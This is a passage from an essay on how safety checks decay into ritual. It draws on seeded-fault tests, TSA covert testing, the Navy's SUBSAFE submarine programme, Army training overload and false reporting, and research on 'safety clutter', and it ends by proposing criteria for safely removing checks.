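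A seeded fault is most dangerous when reviewers have stopped checking carefully, which is also when the test is most needed. In the example, a ritual reviewer would let 18 of the 20 faults through, and the factory might build from one of those drawings. A false dose planted in a hospital's prescriptions could reach a patient if the pharmacist missed it. Fake weapons on a screen avoid this problem because they exist only in the image. Anthropic likewise changed only the command that its testers saw, and Litvak planted errors in copies of papers that were already public. If faults have to be planted in live work, someone other than the reviewer needs a list of them, and a later step has to block the work until all of them have been removed. A team that can't guarantee this should use copies, even though reviewers may find the copies easier to spot.

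Testing people without telling them can also make them resentful, especially if their employer uses the results against them. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to how many fake weapons they catch, and European rules require extra training for those who score too low. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. In the last six months of their data, 82% of screeners hadn't seen enough images for their scores to reach 0.8, and none had seen enough to reach 0.9. Bad luck would have put some screeners near the minimum score, giving them good reason to complain.

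Resentment matters for safety because staff who resent covert tests have a reason to warn each other about them. The TSA seems to have understood this, at least in principle. *Covert Testing*, an archived page from the TSA's website, describes the tests as a search for weaknesses in training, procedures and equipment, and says that testers discuss the results with the officers afterwards. An employer that wants honest results would do well to use them first to fix the system, and to tell staff in advance that tests will happen, but not when.

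People can also learn the wrong lesson from a test. Screeners who only ever see fake weapons may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them an item in it isn't fake. Buser and colleagues give this as one reason to keep running covert tests with real objects. The ICO suggests similar "mystery shopping exercises", in which an organisation gives deliberately misleading information to the people who review its AI decisions. It lists these only as an option to consider. Reviewers who came to expect such tricks might start distrusting sound information too.

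Tests can become rituals, like the safeguards they are meant to examine. After each failure, TSA testers had to record whether the screener had lacked knowledge, lacked skill or not taken the procedure seriously enough. GAO auditors watched headquarters testers do this and found that they usually chose the same answer. The testers said they chose it by default after ruling out the other two. The agency could use the resulting database of causes to plan training, but many of the entries reflected how the testers filled in the form.

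The same archived TSA page describes a better practice, in which testers switch to something harder once officers begin to catch a particular kind of test consistently. This keeps the test informative, but the detection rate may fall just as the screeners are improving. An agency that reports the rate to its funders every quarter will therefore be tempted to keep using the easier test.

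## The US Navy's submarine safety programme and the case for fewer checks

The US Navy kept destroyers on patrol in Japan with expired certifications, but it also runs SUBSAFE, a submarine safety programme that is one of the most admired safeguards anywhere. SUBSAFE dates from 1963, and the Columbia accident board cited it as a model for NASA. The programme is strict and generates a lot of paperwork, which makes it a difficult case for a group of safety researchers who think safeguards decay largely because organisations have too many of them.

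### The loss of the Thresher

On 10 April 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody knows the exact cause, but the admiral in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003).

The Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that this didn't delay the ship. Of those, 14% were substandard. At that rate, the submarine had more than 400 bad joints. One or more of them probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then shorted out electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The system for blowing water out of the ballast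 tanks also failed, probably because moisture froze in its pipes.

The shipyard's check had worked, finding about 20 bad joints in a small sample. That was good reason to test the other joints, but the Thresher went to sea with the rest untested.

### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months. Its purpose is to keep seawater out of a submarine and to make sure the submarine can recover if water gets in. Engineers mark a boundary on each submarine's plans around everything that matters for these two goals, and SUBSAFE's rules apply inside it. Fire, weapons and the reactor have their own safety programmes.

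Managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can't relax these rules themselves. A NASA team that studied the programme a few months before the Columbia accident found that the Navy treated the safety requirements as fixed and seldom granted waivers (NASA, 2002). The space shuttle, by contrast, had more than 3,000 waivers.

The Navy certifies a submarine only on recorded evidence, such as weld records, test results and proof that the right material went into the right place. Sullivan said this applies "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Power might have objected that this rule would reject a perfect weld if a form was missing, and could accept a bad one if its paperwork was convincing. To reduce the risk of accepting bad work, SUBSAFE has someone independent review the records, and auditors inspect a sample of the installed equipment. When they audit a shipyard,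 they also watch people work.

Under SUBSAFE, anyone who opens a certified system must first have written authorisation, and the job isn't closed until someone has tested the system and an independent reviewer has checked the paperwork. Boeing's similar rule failed when nobody logged the removal of a door panel. SUBSAFE has the same weakness in principle, so it depends on workers taking the paperwork seriously.

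Three separate groups share authority over certification. Technical experts are responsible for the requirements and decide on any exceptions, programme managers get the submarine built or repaired, and a safety and quality office audits the work. All three groups attend when the programme manager presents the evidence, and any of them can stop the process over an unresolved problem. The separation is incomplete because the audit office and the managers of submarines already in service report to the same senior officer, but NASA's team still considered the office independent.

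After certification, a submarine needs regular inspections. If it misses one, the Navy can bar it from diving unless headquarters grants a waiver. In the surface fleet, by contrast, a lapsed certification led mainly to more paperwork.

The programme also tries to keep staff from forgetting the loss of the Thresher. At annual training, they watch a video about it and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while the trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened. The training also covers the Challenger disaster. Many designers and senior managers go on sea trials, so their own safety depends on the welds.

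Workers have reasons to report their own mistakes. Portsmouth Naval Shipyard holds about 140 inquiries a year into quality problems outside the nuclear plant, and its agreement with the union keeps the results out of disciplinary proceedings. A worker can get into trouble for hiding a mistake but not for making an honest one.

### What the safety record shows

Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. It has lost one since SUBSAFE began, the USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men on board. The Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan told Congress that the evidence pointed to a cause the programme would not have prevented. The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which runs SUBSAFE, says the Navy has never lost a certified submarine.

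At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 20 more submarines by now, so luck can't explain the improvement. But SUBSAFE may not be the only cause. A submarine from 1915 had little in common with a modern nuclear one, and the Navy also changed its designs and operating procedures after the Thresher sank. The older losses include every cause except combat, while SUBSAFE covers only flooding and recovery. A fairer comparison would count losses from flooding for each year a submarine spent at sea, but Sullivan didn't give those figures.

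The record was also perfect in the early 1980s, when SUBSAFE was in trouble.

### How the Navy found its own drift

In 1984, NAVSEA ordered a review of the whole programme to find out whether people were still as disciplined as SUBSAFE required. In September 1985, it set up the safety and quality office as an independent organisation. The office's auditors found discrepancies inside the SUBSAFE boundary, and incidents and breakdowns in SUBSAFE components raised doubts about the quality of the work. The Navy's chief engineer then asked a group of senior people experienced in designing, building, testing and maintaining submarines to investigate. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made the job seem more urgent.

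The reviewers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People were starting to treat standards as goals instead of requirements, and had become lax about aspects of the submarines' configuration, meaning what was installed and how. NASA also turned requirements into goals before the shuttle's return to flight.

The Navy kept the new audit office and assigned it to audit submarines before their sea trials. The Navy began revising the SUBSAFE manual in 1986, and the senior group continued its work until 1988. The official lessons were that compliance is mandatory, that engineering reviews must resolve problems thoroughly, and that safety organisations need enough authority and freedom from outside pressure.

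Many of the features that people admire in SUBSAFE were already in place when complacency set in. The certification rules and the audits dated from 1963, and the manual from 1974. But the Navy looked for complacency before anyone died, and the people who found it worked for an organisation that was prepared to act. The outside teams that warned NASA before the Columbia accident weren't working for an organisation that was prepared to act.

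This history comes almost entirely from the Navy. Even NASA's report went to the submarine community for checking, and the Navy offered clarifying text in many places. Sullivan didn't say how many discrepancies the auditors found, how serious they were, or how long the repairs took. The drift may have been slight and caught early, or the Navy may have been lucky.

The programme came under pressure again after the Cold War. Submarine production fell from five a year to one every two years, and by 1998 NAVSEA was losing about 750 engineers a year. It hired 1,000 new ones by 2002, for a net gain of 300. NASA's team considered SUBSAFE "relatively immune to budget pressures" because a submarine can't operate without certification. Sullivan was less confident and told Congress he worried about having enough technical staff to oversee submarine work properly. The certification rule can ensure that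 audits take place, but the auditors may still lack the time or experience to do them well.

The Navy at least still talks about the danger. Diane Vaughan was the guest speaker at a memorial for the Thresher's crew, where an admiral warned against "ignorance, arrogance, or complacency", according to NAVSEA's *Thresher 59th Remembrance, SUBSAFE Program* (2022).

### The inspector general's 2026 evaluation

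The Defense Department's inspector general published a more recent outside review of SUBSAFE, *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026). It covered maintenance on three Virginia-class attack submarines in the Atlantic fleet that were in port and available at the time. It concluded that the Navy's oversight was effective and made no recommendations.

This oversight has four layers. Inspectors in the crew sign off each repair, the submarine's squadron assesses the crew's work, the Atlantic submarine force audits the squadron, and NAVSEA audits the office that manages attack submarines. In June 2023, a squadron rated the SUBSAFE programme on the USS New Hampshire below standard and listed six deficiencies, two of which needed immediate correction. The squadron would probably not have given that rating if the checks had become a complete ritual. NAVSEA's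 audits in 2024 and 2025 led to 15 recommendations, and the office had carried out 14 of them by April 2026. The remaining one concerned records the office had not kept properly.

The evaluation is weaker evidence about the condition of the submarines. The inspector general's staff interviewed officials and read documents, including the detailed paperwork for only four repair jobs on two of the submarines. The third had gone to sea with its paperwork on board. Engineers helped with the interviews, but the description of the method doesn't mention anyone repeating an inspection or testing a repaired part. This is Power's control of control several layers deep, because the evaluators were reading audits of people who audit other people's checks. The Atlantic force's six audits of the squadrons had rated them satisfactory in every category, which could mean the squadrons were excellent or the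 audits were easy to pass. Back-checks on a few finished repairs would have helped to distinguish between the two.

### More training than the year had room for

For US Army officers, the problem was the number of requirements. A 2002 study at the Army War College added up all the training that higher headquarters required of a company commander. It came to 297 days a year, but the commander had only 256 days available. A company that spent all 256 days on compulsory training could therefore have honestly reported completing about 86% of it.

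According to *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), companies rarely had the option of reporting 86%. Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, retired officers who taught at the War College, spoke with scores of officers and some civilians. Most officers first insisted that they never filed false reports, but after about 20 minutes they usually started to describe how they did it. One squad had its smartest soldier take an online course nine times, once for each member. Another unit gathered its soldiers around a radio, told them "Don't touch girls", and recorded this as the quarter's training on preventing sexual assault.

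Pentagon staff who received these reports knew they were unreliable, and one said that "nobody believes the data". As with Gujarat's old pollution audits, few of the people who handled the false records believed them.

Skipping requirements could do harm because officers disagreed about which ones mattered. They said that requests to evacuate casualties were prompt and accurate, because everyone knew what those were for. But some thought it acceptable not to report that a soldier had fired a weapon by accident, while others considered that a serious breach of discipline. One captain falsified how far a lieutenant had been from a bomb, so that the lieutenant wouldn't be evacuated for a possible brain injury while the unit was changing leaders. The captain believed this protected the soldiers, even though it defeated the report's purpose of protecting the lieutenant.

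An overloaded organisation is therefore already removing checks. Junior officers each decide for themselves which ones to drop, and their reports hide these decisions from everyone above them.

Wong and Gerras didn't count how many officers filed false reports, so their claim that most officers routinely lie goes further than their evidence. They also didn't measure whether overloaded units were worse prepared. A War College study had already called inaccurate reporting "rampant" in 1970, so the more recent growth in requirements can't be the whole explanation. However, a captain quoted in 1970 also blamed impossible demands.

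### Safety clutter

In 2018, the safety researcher Andrew Rae and his colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make the work safer. Some duplicate each other, some apply a sensible rule in the wrong place, and some hide a simple precaution in too much detail. Clutter accumulates because safety tasks are easier to add than to remove. Organisations regularly add tasks after accidents but seldom have an occasion to review the old ones.

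Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, explain why useless tasks survive. "Safety work" is what an organisation does to manage safety, such as filling in risk assessments, and "the safety of work" is the prevention of injuries. Prevention is very hard to measure, so organisations use evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan regard safety work as mainly a performance, but they don't think organisations can simply stop doing it, because a builder who can't convince clients and regulators that a site is safe may not be allowed to build. Meyer and Rowan made much the same point about official procedures in general.

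The people who do safety work may not know what it is for. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found in their fieldwork that safety professionals often could not state the objective of their tasks (*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*).

*Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) collected examples from 18 people in Australian construction, including contractors, regulators and union representatives. One had seen 32 pages of safety instructions for one job. Another said theirs had reached 60 to 90 pages, and because nobody read them, workers now had to fill in a short risk card as well. A third worked for a company that could track its vehicles live but still made drivers complete a journey form.

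In *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, Dekker and Pitzer (2015) go further and argue that safety bureaucracy can itself make large accidents more likely, because paperwork replaces real thinking about risk and years of good safety figures make people feel invulnerable. In 2008, two years before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP warned that it had "too many risk processes", which had become too complicated to manage effectively. This doesn't show that having fewer processes would have prevented the blowout.

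Even a procedure that people follow may change little. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes three months of observation at a water company. Repair crews often stopped a job and passed it to another crew, usually because the other crew could do it better. Safety procedures sometimes led crews to think about stopping, but rarely to stop. If a crew couldn't follow a procedure at a site, the next crew probably couldn't either, so handing over the job seemed pointless.

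All this is good evidence that many people find their safety work useless, but much weaker evidence that removing it would prevent injuries. For *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues held three focus groups and visited 11 American building sites, and they acknowledge that a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries needs more evidence. Lim and colleagues write that the consequences of removing supposed clutter "remain empirically untested".

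Logan Water, an Australian water utility, has tried reducing its safety checks with its contractor Downer. After a trial that began in 2019, they decided to abandon the cards that workers filled in before each task, cut generic material from inductions and meetings, and simplify their written work methods. They kept work permits, with a warning to use them carefully. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* promotes worthwhile benefits, but workers can be happier and more productive without being safer.

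Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, complain that their own field produces plenty of theories but very few good tests of whether anything works, which leaves no empirical basis for preferring one way of managing safety over another. This is slightly too pessimistic, given the randomised inspections in California, but the complaint applies to critics of safety bureaucracy as much as to its defenders.

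### Why SUBSAFE's paperwork is different

SUBSAFE keeps the evidence for its certifications throughout a submarine's life, so a large amount of paperwork can't by itself turn a safeguard into a ritual. Whether anyone needs the record matters more. A submarine can be kept in port because a weld record is missing, but if a company is already tracking a vehicle, a missing journey form has no effect on it.

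The Navy also has to make time for SUBSAFE, because a submarine without certification is no use to it, whereas the Army gave its companies more training without giving them more days. A single committee of admirals and senior civilians decides what SUBSAFE covers and approves changes to its policy, but many headquarters can add to an Army company's requirements, and each may believe that its own addition is small and important.

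However, a narrow programme doesn't necessarily mean a light workload, because the people who build and run submarines also have to satisfy the programmes for fire, weapons and the reactor. In July 1986, while the Navy was reviewing SUBSAFE, a U.S. Naval Institute article reported that a ship's commanding officer had complained that preparing for equipment inspections took nearly all the available time. A narrow programme also leaves out some hazards, such as fire, which SUBSAFE was never meant to control. After a fire broke out on the submarine USS Bonefish in 1988, the Navy added the incident to its annual training.

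Dekker and Pitzer argue that strict compliance can be dangerous because no procedure can anticipate every situation. Their argument is strongest when people have to improvise, as a crew does when fighting a flood. SUBSAFE mostly governs how people design, build and repair submarines, so it contradicts their argument less than it seems to. An engineer can specify a weld in advance, and someone else can measure whether it meets the specification.

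### When removing a check is safe

Managers who are behind schedule can easily persuade themselves that a check is unnecessary. In the 1990s, NASA described its cuts to shuttle inspections as streamlining. The people who carry out a check may also believe it is useless, especially if it guards against something rare. If an inspection catches a potentially fatal fault once every 20 years on average, someone who has done it for five years has about a 78% chance of never having seen it catch one. So although asking workers what to remove is a good way to find duplicate forms, it is a poor way to judge inspections for rare faults.

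The Navy has removed requirements from its submarine work because it learned something about the equipment or the hazard, not because there hadn't been an accident lately. According to NASA, the Navy's maintenance planners used reliability data from several classes of submarine to replace overcautious requirements from the late 1960s. The Navy also redrew the SUBSAFE boundary, partly because submarines had become better at recovering from floods.

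This suggests a rule for telling decluttering from drift. Anyone who wants to remove a check should name the hazard it is meant to catch and show that the hazard has gone, that something else catches it at least as well, or that the check misses it when it is present. The fact that nothing has gone wrong would not count as a reason. Someone who won't gain time or money from the removal should also have to agree to it.

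Dropping the journey form is easy to justify if live tracking does everything the form was for. Anthropic's decision to replace most approval prompts is also fairly well justified, because the company tested both the old check and the new one, although it stood to gain from the result. NASA's cuts were not justified, because the agency relied on past success. The US surface fleet would need evidence like Anthropic's to justify the cuts it made to inspections after its collisions.

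A check that misses its hazard may be worth fixing rather than abolishing. Raheemy and colleagues distinguish "pure" clutter, which has little value however people do it, from "conditional" clutter, which would be useful in a better form. If a 32-page set of instructions contains one vital precaution, on page 19, the company should put that precaution on a single page. Removing a useless check ends the false reassurance it gave, but if the hazard is serious and no other check catches it, workers still need protection.

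Gathering this evidence takes time, and an Army company whose requirements exceed its available time by 41 days can't wait for a study of each one. Wong and Gerras recommend that a central authority review the whole load and decide what to drop. Its choices would be visible, so people could object to bad ones. They would also let units report 85% when that is the true figure, and use samples or audits instead of an officer's signature for minor matters. The Army is also large enough to drop a course for a random half of its companies and then test soldiers in both halves on what the course was supposed to teach. That wouldn't work for checks against rare disasters, because neither half would have enough accidents to compare. Those checks would have to be tested with seeded faults.

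Under the rule, a requirement can survive just because nobody has time to prove it useless. Headquarters could reduce this problem by asking similar questions before adding a requirement: what hazard it addresses, how anyone would know if it stopped working, and which existing task people should drop to make time for it.
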